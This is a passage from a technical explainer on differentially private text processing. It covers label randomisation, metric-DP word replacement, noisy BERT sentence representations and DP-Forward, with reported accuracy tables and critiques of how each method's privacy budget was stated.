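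Zmushko and colleagues tested a method based on randomised response for the case where the server runs the model and the client keeps the labels. With DeBERTa, a large relative of BERT, accuracy on the SST-2 film reviews was 92.3% at ε = 0.2 and 93.7% at ε = 0.3, compared with 96.9% for ordinary fine-tuning. They tried many settings but found none that trained stably. They also tried to recover the labels from the vectors and gradients available to the server. The strongest attack scored 97 at both values of ε, where 50 is chance and 100 is complete recovery. This does not contradict the guarantee, because a review's label can usually be inferred from its text. A model that has learned to recognise praise will therefore group the positive reviews together whatever noise was added to their labels.

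## Replacing the words of a text at random

Randomising a label leaves the message readable. With word replacement, the patient's phone randomly swaps words for others before sending the message, so the hospital receives only the altered text.

The patient then does not have to trust the hospital, its cloud provider or any future owner of its archive, because none of them has the original message. The altered message is still text, so staff can read it and existing software can process it. Post-processing does not weaken the privacy guarantee, so the hospital can train new classifiers, relabel the messages for a new task or give them to researchers without using more of the privacy budget. With gradient noise, every new model trained on the raw messages adds to the total ε. Replacement also covers the messages that patients later send to the trained classifier, since the phone can alter those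 too.

The best-known method comes from Feyisetan, Drake and colleagues at Amazon, in *Privacy- and Utility-Preserving Textual Analysis via Calibrated Multivariate Perturbations* (2019). They wanted a filter that takes in and returns text, and that handles each record separately so that a dataset can keep growing.

### Why randomised response fails on words

Randomised response could treat each word as a label with 30,000 possible values (about the size of BERT's vocabulary). It would keep a word with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 29,999). At ε = 1 this is about 1 in 11,000, and the replacement is equally likely to be any other word in the vocabulary. Keeping a word half the time requires ε = ln(29,999) ≈ 10.3 per word. By composition, a message of 20 words has a total budget of about 206, which allows an observer's odds to shift by a factor of more than 10⁸⁹.

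Favouring words of similar meaning helps only a little. Suppose 100 words could stand in for "slept", and the phone makes each of them e^ε times as likely as any unrelated word. At ε = 1, those 100 words together get only 0.9% of the probability, because local differential privacy requires every word to have a real chance of turning into any other, and almost all other words are unrelated.

### Metric differential privacy

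Metric differential privacy relaxes this requirement for words that are far apart in meaning. Let d(x, x′) be a distance between two inputs. A randomised procedure M satisfies the definition if, for all inputs x and x′ and every output y,

Pr[M(x) = y] ≤ e^(ε·d(x, x′)) · Pr[M(x′) = y].

The distance must be a metric, meaning that it is zero only between identical inputs, is the same in both directions, and is never longer than the route through a third input. If the distance between any two different words is 1, the definition becomes ordinary local differential privacy.

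The idea came from research on location data. A phone can report a point near its true position, so an observer learns the part of town but cannot be sure of the street. For text, the distance between two words measures how differently people use them, and the distance between two messages of the same length is the sum of the distances between their corresponding words.

ε is now a budget per unit of distance, so its meaning depends on how one measures distance. If all the distances double, the same ε allows the square of the old factor. Feyisetan and colleagues say that they make no claim to a guarantee in the traditional sense of differential privacy, and that their ε is in general not comparable with the usual one.

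### From a word to a vector and back

The mechanism needs a word embedding, a table that gives every word a vector. Developers build the table from large amounts of public text in such a way that words with similar contexts have nearby vectors. Feyisetan and colleagues used two public tables, GloVe and fastText. For each word of a message, the phone does the following:

1. Look up the word's vector, which has n numbers.
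2. Draw a random direction by drawing n numbers from a standard normal distribution and dividing them all by the length of the resulting vector.
3. Draw a random length from a Gamma distribution with shape n and scale 1/ε. The average length is n/ε.
4. Move from the word's vector in that direction by that length.
5. Output the word whose vector is nearest to the point reached.

Suppose that each vector has only two numbers and that the vocabulary has three words: "slept" at (0, 0), "rested" at (1, 0) and "ate" at (0, 3). To replace "slept" at ε = 2, the phone draws 0.9 and −0.3, which give the direction (0.95, −0.32). It then draws a length of 0.8 from the Gamma distribution, whose average here is 1. The noisy point is (0.76, −0.25). This is 0.80 from "slept", 0.35 from "rested" and 3.34 from "ate", so the phone sends "rested". If the length had been less than 0.5, half the distance to the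 nearest other word, the phone would have sent "slept" whatever the direction. The length is that short 26% of the time.

The proof works like the one for the Laplace mechanism. Steps 2 and 3 together produce noise whose probability density at a vector z is proportional to exp(−ε‖z‖), where ‖z‖ is the length of z. By the triangle inequality, the densities of reaching any point from "slept" and from "rested" differ by a factor of at most e^(ε·d), where d is the distance between the two words. The same limit applies to the region of points that lead to a given output word. For a longer message, the phone draws the noise for each word independently, so the factors multiply and the distances in the exponent add up.

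In the example, an observer who thought "slept" and "rested" equally likely can become at most 88% sure of one of them. For "slept" and "ate", which are 3 apart, the limit is 99.8%. The observer may therefore learn that the patient wrote about sleep without learning which word she chose. This protection is enough against the threat Feyisetan and colleagues had in mind, that a person's choice of words can identify her. It is much weaker if the patient wants to hide that she sleeps badly.

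### Large vectors and large budgets

The word vectors used in practice have 50 to 768 numbers, and the average length of the noise grows in proportion to that count. With 300 numbers and ε = 10, it is 30. Qu, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Natural Language Understanding with Privacy-Preserving BERT*, applied the mechanism to BERT's table of 768-number vectors for tokens, the words and pieces of words that BERT reads. Even at ε = 175, the noise had an average length of 4.4, while the token vectors were on average less than 2 apart. Yet the mechanism left about 95% of tokens unchanged at this ε.

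A random direction in 768 dimensions is nearly at right angles to the line towards any particular token, so little of the noise moves the point towards that token. A token 1.5 away replaces the original only if the noise moves the point more than 0.75 towards it. At ε = 175 the movement along that line has a standard deviation of 0.16, so a replacement requires a movement of 4.7 standard deviations. At ε = 100 the standard deviation is 0.28, and 2.7 standard deviations are enough. With 30,000 tokens, the noise will often move the point that far towards at least one of them.

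At these settings the formal guarantee offers almost no protection. For two tokens at distance 1, ε = 100 allows their probabilities of producing the same output to differ by a factor of e^100. Developers therefore choose ε by running the mechanism 1,000 times on each word and counting how often the word comes out unchanged and how many different words come out. With 50-number GloVe vectors at ε = 5, Feyisetan and colleagues found that no word came out unchanged more than 500 times and that every word produced at least 300 different outputs. For BERT's tokens, Qu and colleagues found a similar level of protection at ε = 75, where every token produced at least 500 different outputs. These counts describe the mechanism's typical behaviour, and they bound an attacker's success only for the attacks that someone has tried.

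### Later variants

Noise of the same size in every direction is less likely to change a word that has no close neighbours, and rare, revealing words can be isolated in this way. In the two-number example, a word whose nearest neighbour was 4 away would stay unchanged at least 91% of the time at ε = 2. Xu, Aggarwal and colleagues (2020), in *A Differentially Private Text Perturbation Method Using a Regularized Mahalanobis Metric*, stretch the noise along the directions in which the word vectors vary most, so that isolated words change more often while the overall amount of noise stays the same. Arnold, Yesilbas and Weinzierl (2023), in *Guiding Text-to-Text Privatization by Syntax*, found that with strong noise the altered text consists almost entirely of nouns. Their method chooses the closest word with the same part of speech as the original from the 20 words nearest to the noisy point.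 At ε = 10, it kept the part of speech 81.4% of the time.

Other methods draw the replacement directly from a list of words instead of adding noise to the vector. *TEM* (Carvalho, Vasiloudis and Feyisetan, 2021) uses the exponential mechanism. Each candidate's score is minus its distance from the original word, and its probability of being picked is proportional to exp(−ε·distance/2). The division by 2 is necessary because changing the original word to another at distance d can change both a candidate's weight and the sum of all the weights, each by a factor of up to e^(ε·d/2). To save computation, TEM treats all the words beyond a certain distance as one group. In the paper's tests, sentiment classifiers trained on altered IMDb film reviews at ε = 2 reached 75% accuracy with TEM and 52% with the Feyisetan mechanism.

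*1-Diffractor* (Meisenbacher, Chevli and Matthes, 2024) arranges the whole vocabulary in a single list, starting from a random word and repeatedly stepping to the nearest unused word. To replace a word, the phone adds a random whole number to its position and sends the word it finds there. The number is zero 46% of the time at ε = 1 and 5% of the time at ε = 0.1, where the average move is ten places. The method was more than 15 times as fast as earlier ones. However, the privacy guarantee weakens with distance, which here is the number of places between two words in the list. Two random words in a list of 30,000 are on average 10,000 places apart, so even ε = 0.1 lets their probabilities of being replaced by a given word differ by a factor of up to e^1,000.

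### Rewriting with a language model

All these methods choose each word without regard to the words around it, which damages the grammar. A language model can instead write a paraphrase, choosing each token to fit the ones it has already written. Meisenbacher, Lee and Matthes (2025), in *Spend Your Budget Wisely*, credit Mattern and colleagues and Utpala and colleagues, among others, with methods that use generative models to produce more coherent private text.

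Such a model already makes random choices. Given the patient's message and an instruction to paraphrase it, it computes a score u for every token in its vocabulary and picks a token with probability proportional to exp(u/T). T is the temperature, and a higher temperature makes the choices more random. This is the exponential mechanism once the software clips the scores, replacing any score below a fixed minimum a with a and any score above a fixed maximum b with b. The privacy cost of one token follows in three steps:

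1. If the patient had written a different message, the score of any token could differ by at most b − a. Its weight exp(u/T) could therefore differ by a factor of at most e^((b−a)/T).
2. The probability of a token is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights, and this sum could also differ by a factor of at most e^((b−a)/T).
3. The probability could therefore differ by a factor of at most e^(2(b−a)/T), so each token costs ε = 2(b − a)/T.

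The model processes the original message again for every token, so a paraphrase of n tokens has a privacy loss of up to 2n(b − a)/T. If the scores have a range b − a of 10 and the temperature T is 1, the privacy loss is up to 20 per token and up to 400 for a paraphrase of 20 tokens. Limiting it to 1 per token would require a temperature of 20. The highest-scoring token would then be only 1.65 times as likely as the lowest-scoring one, and the output would be close to random.

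If one token has the highest possible score and the other 29,999 have the lowest, (b − a)/T must be 10.3 for the best token to be chosen half the time, which gives a privacy loss bound of 20.6 per token. This is twice the bound for randomised response, because it allows for a different message that raises all the rival scores at once. The language model has an advantage when many tokens are acceptable. If 100 tokens share the highest score, (b − a)/T of 5.7 is enough for one of them to be chosen half the time, and the bound falls to 11.4.

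Although these budgets are large, the guarantee covers any two messages, with no distance term in the exponent. However, the model must not have been trained on the private messages, and the phone must be able to run it.

### Dividing the budget among the words

With a fixed budget for a whole message, the obvious choice is to give every word an equal share. Meisenbacher and colleagues argued in 2025 that a name deserves more protection than a common verb, so it should get a smaller share and hence more noise. They score each word in five ways:

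- how much information the word carries, judged by its rarity in large collections of text
- its part of speech
- whether it belongs to a name of a person, place or organisation
- how little it resembles the rest of the text in meaning
- how much the meaning of the sentence changes without it

They rescale each score to between 0 and 1, average each word's scores, and give words with higher averages less of the budget. If the shares are inversely proportional to the averages, three words with averages of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 and a total budget of 3 would get 1.71, 0.86 and 0.43.

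Meisenbacher and colleagues compared this with an equal split, using 1-Diffractor to replace the words and DeBERTa to classify the resulting text. On the SST-2 film-review sentences, F1 was about 96 without differential privacy.

| Total ε per sentence | ε per word in an equal split | F1, equal split | F1, split by score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.83 | 0.1 | 80.4 | 78.9 |
| 4.16 | 0.5 | 87.2 | 85.3 |
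| 8.31 | 1.0 | 91.2 | 88.9 |

The split by score lowered F1 by 1.5 to 2.3 points, but it usually made it harder for a second classifier to guess who had written a text. On Yelp reviews by ten authors, the F1 of an attacker who trained on altered reviews fell from 92.2 to 88.4 at a total ε of 90.5 per review. But it rose slightly at two other totals, from 80.9 to 82.4 at 18.1 and from 92.7 to 92.9 at 181.

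The stated totals need some caution because composition gives the total only if the shares do not depend on the private text. Here they do, since changing one word of a message can change every word's score and therefore the noise on the unchanged words. The software also does not replace common words such as "the" and "not", and the total does not count them.

### What BERT loses

Feyisetan and colleagues tested their mechanism on BiLSTMs, an older kind of neural network. Qu and colleagues, at Google, fine-tuned BERT on two datasets. SST-2 (SST in the tables below) has 67,000 training sentences. QQP has 363,000 pairs of questions from the website Quora, and the task is to decide whether the two questions mean the same thing. They trained and tested BERT only on altered text, but with the true labels.

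Qu and colleagues compared two versions of the mechanism. In one, the user's device sends the replacement words. In the other, it skips step 5 and sends the noisy token vectors. Both have the same privacy guarantee, because finding the nearest word is post-processing. Their metric budget η plays the same role as ε here.

| ε | SST tokens unchanged | SST, replaced words | SST, noisy vectors | QQP, replaced words | QQP, noisy vectors |
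|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.5% | 49.2% | 51.3% | 63.2% | 63.7% |
| 75 | 10.8% | 59.1% | 53.1% | 64.9% | 63.2% |
| 100 | 34.0% | 70.3% | 53.0% | 72.4% | 63.2% |
| 125 | 63.5% | 83.6% | 56.1% | 82.7% | 63.2% |
| 150 | 85.0% | 89.7% | 56.7% | 87.6% | 64.5% |
| 175 | 95.1% | 91.5% | 59.8% | 89.8% | 63.5% |
| No privacy | 100% | 92.9% | 92.9% | 91.1% | 91.1% |

Accuracy recovers as more of the original words are kept. At ε = 150, BERT lost only 3.2 points on SST, but 85% of the tokens were unchanged. At ε = 100, with about a third of the tokens unchanged, it lost 22.6 points. The example sentence "the emotions are raw and will strike a nerve" became "fine abused are primitive it will slaughter us nerve" at ε = 100 and did not change at ε = 175.

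Noisy vectors did much worse than replaced words, although they contain at least as much information. On QQP the score was exactly 63.18% at three of the six settings, so BERT was probably giving the same answer for every pair there. BERT was pre-trained only on clean token vectors, and noise several times longer than the distances between tokens produces inputs unlike those in its pre-training. Replacing each noisy vector with the nearest word's vector makes the inputs familiar again. The BiLSTM did slightly better than BERT on noisy vectors (62.2% on SST at ε = 175) and worse on replaced words (82.1%).

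### Pre-training BERT on altered text

Qu and colleagues then prepared BERT for the noise by continuing its pre-training on books and Wikipedia, which they altered with the same mechanism and the same ε. Since this text was public, the extra pre-training used none of the users' privacy budget. In the most successful version, they trained BERT to predict the original hidden word from an altered context. The table shows accuracy after this extra pre-training.

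| ε | SST, replaced words | SST, noisy vectors | QQP, replaced words | QQP, noisy vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 59.1% | 60.9% | 66.9% | 71.2% |
| 100 | 72.3% | 70.4% | 76.0% | 77.9% |
| 125 | 84.1% | 78.1% | 83.5% | 82.5% |
| 150 | 90.3% | 84.0% | 87.9% | 85.2% |
| 175 | 92.2% | 86.9% | 89.9% | 86.9% |

Noisy vectors gained the most, up to 27 points on SST, and overtook replaced words on QQP at ε = 75 and 100. The extra information in the vectors is useful once BERT has learned to use it. Replaced words gained 3.6 points on QQP at ε = 100. Their 2-point gain on SST could be due to chance, because the validation set has only 872 sentences.

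Qu and colleagues had to keep the table of token vectors fixed during this pre-training. When they let it change, training moved the vectors so that the same noise was less likely to turn one token into another. Accuracy improved at the same ε, but protection fell. This is a weakness of metric differential privacy in general, because anyone who can change the distances can change how much protection a given ε provides.

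Extra pre-training cannot restore everything. In *Disentangling the Linguistic Competence of Privacy-Preserving BERT*, Arnold, Kemmerzell and Schreiner (2023) trained BERT from scratch on Wikipedia text that the Feyisetan mechanism had altered at ε = 10. Its perplexity was 61.45, compared with 6.82 for a BERT trained on the original text. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words that would give the same uncertainty. They found that the BERT trained on altered text still encoded single words largely as well, but encoded the relationships between groups of words less well. This would harm a classifier that relies on words such as "sleepless" less than one that depends on who did what to whom.

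### Comparing the word-level methods

Each new method came with its own tests, so Meisenbacher, Nandakumar and colleagues ran the same tests on seven of them in *A Comparative Analysis of Word-Level Metric Differential Privacy* (2024). They altered samples of IMDb reviews and AG News articles and trained an LSTM, a simpler relative of the BiLSTM, on the results. The table shows accuracy with 300-dimensional GloVe vectors.

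| Method | IMDb, ε = 1 | IMDb, ε = 5 | IMDb, ε = 10 | AG News, ε = 1 | AG News, ε = 5 | AG News, ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feyisetan mechanism | 50.9% | 56.8% | 75.0% | 51.3% | 69.6% | 82.5% |
| Mahalanobis noise | 52.0% | 54.1% | 67.9% | 53.1% | 68.3% | 85.8% |
| Vickrey | 53.7% | 59.0% | 69.2% | 46.3% | 69.7% | 81.9% |
| TEM | 50.3% | 81.9% | 83.2% | 60.1% | 84.0% | 81.8% |
| SanText | 71.2% | 68.9% | 69.4% | 73.2% | 74.1% | 74.1% |
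| Gumbel | 81.6% | 81.1% | 81.2% | 83.5% | 84.8% | 84.7% |
| SynTF | 76.0% | 76.0% | 76.2% | 83.7% | 82.6% | 82.4% |
| No privacy | 84.5% | 84.5% | 84.5% | 84.3% | 84.3% | 84.3% |

Vickrey sometimes takes the second-nearest word to the noisy point. SanText picks a word at random, favoring closer ones, and Gumbel chooses at random among a few close candidates. SynTF, an older method outside metric differential privacy, picks dictionary synonyms. Gumbel looks best on accuracy, but its accuracy hardly depends on ε, which suggests that ε has little control over how much the method changes the text. Gumbel also had few possible outputs per word, so it hides less than the less accurate methods.

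One sample review shows the cause of TEM's jump between ε = 1 and ε = 5. TEM replaced every word with an unrelated one at ε = 1 and returned the review unchanged at ε = 5, apart from common words removed before the test. The exponential mechanism makes such jumps likely. Suppose a vocabulary has 30,000 words, all at distance 6 from the original, and TEM has no distance limit. Each word then has weight e^(−3ε), compared with 1 for the original. The original survives less than 0.1% of the time at ε = 1 and 99% of the time at ε = 5. Carvalho and colleagues themselves say that the formal protection is not significant from ε = 4 upwards. The Feyisetan mechanism adds more noise than its guarantee requires, so it still alters text at settings where the guarantee is weak.

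In *1-Diffractor*, Meisenbacher and colleagues fine-tuned BERT for one epoch on a tenth of the SST-2 training data and reached 90.0% without privacy.

| ε | Feyisetan mechanism | Mahalanobis noise | TEM | 1-Diffractor, best version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 53.8% | 54.7% | 53.1% | 71.8% |
| 1 | 53.0% | 54.0% | 51.3% | 85.4% |
| 5 | 57.4% | 53.8% | 89.3% | 89.8% |
| 10 | 59.5% | 59.4% | 89.1% | 89.7% |
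| 25 | 80.1% | 74.9% | 90.1% | 89.7% |
| 50 | 86.2% | 85.3% | 90.2% | 89.7% |

The Feyisetan mechanism and TEM measure distance in the same way, so the same ε gives them the same formal guarantee. The ε values in the 1-Diffractor column are on a different scale because that mechanism measures distance by counting places in a list, and each figure in the column is the best of six versions. It is fairer to compare results by the share of words left unchanged. The version that reached 85.4% at ε = 1 leaves 46% of words unchanged. Its accuracy is a little above the 83.6% that Qu and colleagues measured with 63.5% of tokens unchanged, though their BERT had ten times as much training data. At ε = 0.1 the same version leaves only 5% of words unchanged but still reached 71.8%. Many of its substitutes must therefore be close enough in meaning to show whether a reviewer liked the film.

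## Adding noise to the sentence representation

Word replacement adds noise to each word separately, so the guarantee for a whole message weakens with every extra word. The patient's phone could instead add noise to the single vector that BERT produces from her message.

Du, Yue and colleagues (2023) argue for adding noise to the sentence vector in *Sanitizing Sentence Embeddings (and Labels) for Local Differential Privacy*. BERT's vector has 768 numbers, while the gradient for the whole model has more than 110 million. Total noise grows with the number of values, so the vector needs far less. The vector also reflects the whole sentence, and one privacy guarantee covers all of it.

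Like word replacement, representation noise also protects the messages that patients send to the finished classifier. Gradient noise protects only the training messages, so a patient who writes next year sends her message unprotected unless the hospital puts the entire model on her phone. Du and colleagues' fine-tuning on the SST-2 film-review sentences took about 74 seconds with or without representation noise. They cite an estimate that DP-SGD takes 10 to 100 times as long as ordinary fine-tuning.

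On the other hand, the phone has to run BERT, and the hospital's staff cannot read what it sends.

### From message to noisy vector

For each training message, the phone and the hospital's server do the following:

1. The server sends the phone the current version of BERT and a small matrix, M₁.
2. The phone runs the message through BERT and scales the resulting vector to length 1.
3. The phone multiplies the vector by M₁, which reduces the 768 numbers to, say, 16.
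4. The phone adds noise and sends the result.
5. The server multiplies the noisy vector by a second matrix, M₂, which restores 768 numbers, and passes it to the output layer.

Both matrices start with random entries, and training adjusts them along with the rest of the model. Step 5 is post-processing, so it uses no privacy budget.

Du and colleagues tried two kinds of noise. One is the Laplace noise that Feyisetan and colleagues used for word vectors, which has a random direction and a random length that averages m/ε for a vector of m numbers. The phone then scales the noisy vector back to length 1, because classifiers train better on vectors of equal length.

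The Purkayastha mechanism directly picks a new unit vector with probability density proportional to e^(−εθ), where θ is the angle in radians between the new vector and the original vector v. The phone draws θ with density proportional to e^(−εθ) · sin^(m−2)(θ), picks a random unit vector u perpendicular to v, and sends cos θ · v + sin θ · u.

Both versions satisfy metric differential privacy by the same triangle-inequality argument used for word vectors. The distance between two messages is the angle between their vectors in the Purkayastha version and the straight-line distance between their vectors in the Laplace version.

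If the label is private too, the phone applies randomised response to it with a separate budget. The two random draws are independent, so their probability ratios multiply. With a budget of ε₁ for the text and ε₂ for the label, the probabilities of any given output from two text-label pairs differ by a factor of at most e^(ε₁·d + ε₂), where d is the distance between the two texts.

### Why 16 numbers work and 768 do not

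The table shows accuracy on SST-2 at ε = 10, with true labels. Du and colleagues added noise to both the training and test sentences. The values in the two noise columns come from the formula for the Laplace version.

| Numbers in the vector | Average noise length | Typical noise in one direction | Laplace | Purkayastha | No noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.6 | 0.41 | 92.1% | 92.4% | 93.4% |
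| 32 | 3.2 | 0.57 | 88.3% | 88.5% | 92.4% |
| 64 | 6.4 | 0.81 | 83.3% | 80.5% | 92.7% |
| 128 | 12.8 | 1.1 | 75.6% | 75.3% | 92.4% |
| 256 | 25.6 | 1.6 | 67.9% | 66.6% | 92.3% |
| 512 | 51.2 | 2.3 | 63.0% | 51.0% | 92.9% |
| 768 | 76.8 | 2.8 | 55.2% | 50.9% | 92.1% |

The original vector has length 1. With 768 numbers, the noise is on average 76.8 times as long, and accuracy is close to the 50% expected from guessing. With 16 numbers, the noise is still longer than the vector, but accuracy is almost the same as without noise. This is because the classifier's prediction depends mainly on where the vector lies along the direction that separates positive from negative reviews. The noise along any one direction has a standard deviation of √(m + 1)/ε, which is 0.41 for 16 numbers. If positive reviews lie near +1 and negative ones near −1 along that direction, the noise rarely moves a review to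 the wrong side.

The Purkayastha mechanism also preserves less of the original vector as the number of dimensions grows. At ε = 10, the most likely angle between the original and its replacement is 54° with 16 dimensions and 89° with 768, where the replacement retains almost nothing of the original.

Shortening the vector lowers performance only slightly on these tasks, since a yes-or-no decision needs few numbers. But Du and colleagues saw clear losses on a few harder tasks when the vector had fewer than about 10 numbers, even without noise. With 16 numbers and ε = 10, the Laplace version reached 87.9% on IMDb film reviews, against 89.1% without noise. On QNLI, where the model decides whether a passage contains the answer to a question, it reached 90.5% against 90.8%. The Laplace version outperformed the Purkayastha mechanism at ε = 4 and below, by as much as 14 points on QNLI.

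Protecting the labels as well, with ε₁ fixed at 8 and the label budget ε₂ between 0.5 and 3, lowered accuracy by a further 1 to 19 points. All three tasks have two labels, so at ε₂ = 0.5 randomised response flips 38% of the labels.

Du and colleagues also tested whether an attacker could infer a film's genre from the vector of its review. A small neural network was 65.9% accurate on clean vectors. On noisy vectors at ε = 8, it predicted "action" every time and was 27.6% accurate. This attack failed on the noisy vectors, but a better one might succeed.

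### What ε = 10 amounts to

Each epoch uses a fresh noisy vector of every message, and the budgets of these vectors add up under composition. Du and colleagues trained for three epochs without stating whether ε = 10 covers one epoch or all of them. If each vector had only a third of the budget, the typical noise in one direction would be 1.2, and no classifier could get more than about 80% of the noisy test sentences right. The reported accuracy of 92% is therefore possible only if ε = 10 applies to each vector. The total budget for a training message is then 30 per unit of distance, rather than 10.

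The theorem measures distance between the original BERT vectors, but the phone adds noise after multiplying by M₁, so the guarantee depends on distances between the reduced vectors. Du and colleagues argue that M₁ behaves like a random projection, which roughly preserves distances. But training adjusts M₁ to separate the classes, and a matrix that does this well moves some messages further apart. Two messages 0.2 radians apart should have output probabilities within a factor of e² ≈ 7 of each other. If M₁ moves them 1.5 radians apart, the limit becomes e^15, or about 3 million. The hospital's server, which the patient does not trust, supplies both BERT and M₁ and so controls the distances.

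Converting to plain local differential privacy, which has no distance in it, avoids this problem. The angle between two vectors is never more than π, whatever M₁ does, so ε = 10 for the Purkayastha mechanism is a plain budget of about 31 per epoch and 94 for three epochs. The straight-line distance between two vectors of length 1 is at most 2, so the Laplace version has a budget of 20 per epoch and 60 in total, provided that the phone rescales the reduced vector to length 1 before adding noise. Du and colleagues describe budgets below 10 as strong privacy and budgets of 20 or more as weak, a scale that comes from work on plain local differential privacy. On that scale, both versions are weak even for a single epoch.

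The third gap concerns BERT and M₁, which run before the noise is added. Their gradients depend on the clean message, and the server cannot compute them from the noisy vector alone. If the phones send these gradients, the stated guarantee does not cover them. Keeping BERT and M₁ fixed would close the gap. The phone could then send one noisy vector for the server to reuse in every epoch, as with randomised labels, so the privacy budget would count only once.

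### A limit on accuracy for protected messages

Plain local differential privacy also limits how accurate any classifier can be on protected messages. The server's prediction from a noisy message is post-processing, so it is also ε-private. For a task with two equally common labels, the prediction therefore cannot be more accurate than randomised response on the label, which is 73% accurate at ε = 1. A better model or a larger training set cannot raise this limit, because the noise is in the message that the server has to classify.

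The limit on accuracy comes from protecting the messages sent for prediction. Gradient noise avoids it because the classifier receives new messages unaltered. If a published accuracy is above the limit, the real privacy budget is larger than the stated one.

### DP-Forward

*DP-FP* (2021) proposes limiting the size of the representation and adding Gaussian noise to it during the forward pass, when the model computes its prediction. DP-Forward (2023) develops this idea for BERT with a plain local privacy guarantee.

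Developers can add the noise to the initial token vectors, the output of any of BERT's 12 layers, or the final sentence vector. The phone runs BERT up to the chosen point, adds the noise and sends the result to the server, which runs the remaining layers.

The difficult step is bounding the sensitivity. A small change in the input to BERT's attention layers can change their output by any amount. The phone therefore scales the whole representation to a fixed length C. Two representations of length C are furthest apart when they point in opposite directions, so the sensitivity is 2C. A mistake in bounding sensitivity invalidated the proof for ADePT, an earlier method that rewrites text.

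When the sensitivity is fixed, the standard deviation of Gaussian noise in each number of the representation doesn't depend on how many numbers there are. For Laplace-type noise, it grows with the square root of the count. DP-Forward uses Gaussian noise, so it can keep all 768 numbers. At ε = 8, it reached 87.4% on SST-2 with 768 numbers and 88.3% with 16.

The method's developers tested it on SST-2, IMDb and QQP (Quora question pairs). SST-2 and QQP belong to GLUE, a standard collection of language-understanding tests. The table shows accuracy with true labels and with noise added to the final sentence vector, at δ = 10⁻⁵.

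| ε | SST-2 | IMDb | QQP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 55.2% | 53.5% | 63.1% |
| 1 | 60.2% | 56.8% | 63.5% |
| 2 | 66.9% | 62.2% | 67.5% |
| 4 | 77.4% | 70.9% | 76.9% |
| 8 | 87.4% | 81.1% | 86.5% |
| No privacy | 91.8% | 83.8% | 90.2% |

About 63% of the QQP pairs have the same answer, so the classifier learned almost nothing there at ε = 1 or below.

These accuracies are higher than the stated noise allows. At ε = 4, a sensitivity of 2 requires noise with a standard deviation of about 2.2 in every direction. The best possible classifier for two opposite vectors of length 1 checks which side of the midpoint the noisy vector is on, and it would be right 68% of the time. The reported figures are 77.4% on SST-2 and 70.9% on IMDb, which both have nearly equal numbers of positive and negative reviews. At ε = 8 the limit is 80%, and the reported figures are 87.4% and 81.1%. The experiments most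 likely scaled the noise to a sensitivity of 1, the length of the vector, instead of 2. The results closely fit noise of half the required size, as does the developers' figure of about 0.6 for the noise at ε = 8. If so, the actual privacy budgets for the ε = 4 and ε = 8 rows are about 9 and 19.

### Comparing DP-Forward with gradient noise

The developers also compared DP-Forward with DP-SGD. DP-SGD's guarantee is central and covers labels, so to match it they added randomised response, which keeps each label with probability 0.9, and assumed that a third party shuffles the noisy messages before the server receives them. The server then can't tell who sent which message, so a large local budget becomes a much smaller central one. The table shows accuracy at these central budgets, with DP-Forward's noise added to the final sentence vector.

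| Central ε | SST-2, DP-Forward | SST-2, DP-SGD | IMDb, DP-Forward | IMDb, DP-SGD | QQP, DP-Forward | QQP, DP-SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| about 1 | 88.7% | 86.5% | 81.0% | 77.8% | 89.9% | 82.2% |
| about 3 | 90.1% | 87.1% | 81.6% | 78.3% | 89.9% | 83.5% |
| about 8 | 90.6% | 87.6% | 82.7% | 79.0% | 90.4% | 84.3% |

DP-Forward did better on all three tasks, by up to 7.7 points, and used about a third of the time and memory. Accuracy depended heavily on where the noise was added. With noise on the token vectors at the start, accuracy at ε ≈ 8 was only 62.8% on SST-2 and 50% on IMDb. Noise added early passes through every later layer, and the matrix of token vectors is far larger than the final vector.

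The comparison favours DP-Forward in several ways. Its central budget depends on shuffling, and only the much weaker local guarantee would hold against anyone who could link a noisy message to its sender. The developers computed the central budget as if each step drew one message at random, although a shuffled dataset uses every message exactly once per epoch. *Bridging the Privacy Accounting Gap in DP-SGD* shows that the same assumption can greatly overstate the privacy of DP-SGD. The budgets for DP-Forward may therefore be too low, and more so if the noise was also half the required size.

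The gradients for the layers before the noise are a larger problem because computing them requires the raw text. DP-Forward's developers acknowledge that the server would have to freeze these layers to avoid using it. They also describe using a trusted party, or having phones compute the gradients and combine them with cryptography so that the server sees only the sum. Neither option adds noise to the gradients, so the updated layers can still carry traces of the messages. The developers updated these layers in their experiments because it improved accuracy. DP-SGD adds noise to every gradient it uses, so its privacy budget covers the whole released model, while DP-Forward's covers only the noisy vectors. A fair comparison would freeze the earlier layers, which would probably lower DP-Forward's accuracy.

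### Learning how much noise to add

The methods above add noise without regard to what the numbers in a vector mean. Two methods from 2026 learn where to add it. SPARSE, from *Concept-Aware Privacy Mechanisms* (2026), lets the user name the concepts to hide, learns which numbers in the vector reveal them, and adds more noise to those numbers. In tests on six datasets with three embedding models, it leaked less information and gave better accuracy than earlier differentially private methods. The gain depends on naming the right concepts, because information about unlisted concepts gets less noise.

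*Differential Privacy for Transformer Embeddings with Nonparametric Variational Information Bottleneck* (El Zein and Henderson, 2026) instead uses the classification task to determine which information to hide with noise. It trains the model with an information bottleneck, a penalty on how much a representation reveals about its input. The penalty pushes the model to hide information with noise, but the model keeps what it needs to predict the label because losing that would raise its loss.

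El Zein and Henderson's method, NVDP, shares a vector for every token instead of one for the whole text. An extra transformer layer on top of BERT computes a mean, a variance and a weight for each token. NVDP then draws random vectors and weights from the distributions these numbers define, and shares only these samples. El Zein and Henderson removed the connection that normally carries a layer's input past its attention step, because it would have let vectors through without noise. A larger penalty produces more noise and can drop some tokens entirely.

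The variance depends on the text, so there is no fixed noise scale from which to prove a privacy bound for all texts. El Zein and Henderson instead measured privacy on the test set with Rényi divergence, which describes how far apart two output distributions are. A higher order gives more weight to rare, revealing outputs. At order 1, the divergence is the average log ratio of the two probabilities, and at infinite order it is the largest log ratio, which is the ε of pure differential privacy. They used order 1.1, close to the average, and reported the largest divergence over all pairs of test texts.

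They also reported a Bayesian ε, which compares the output for one text with the output for a text drawn at random from the data. The table shows results for two GLUE tasks.

| Penalty weight | SST-2 accuracy | SST-2 largest divergence | SST-2 Bayesian ε | QQP accuracy | QQP F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 91.7% | 1.00 | 11.19 | 88.3% | 68.9 |
| 0.01 | 91.7% | 0.19 | 10.90 | 86.5% | 67.9 |
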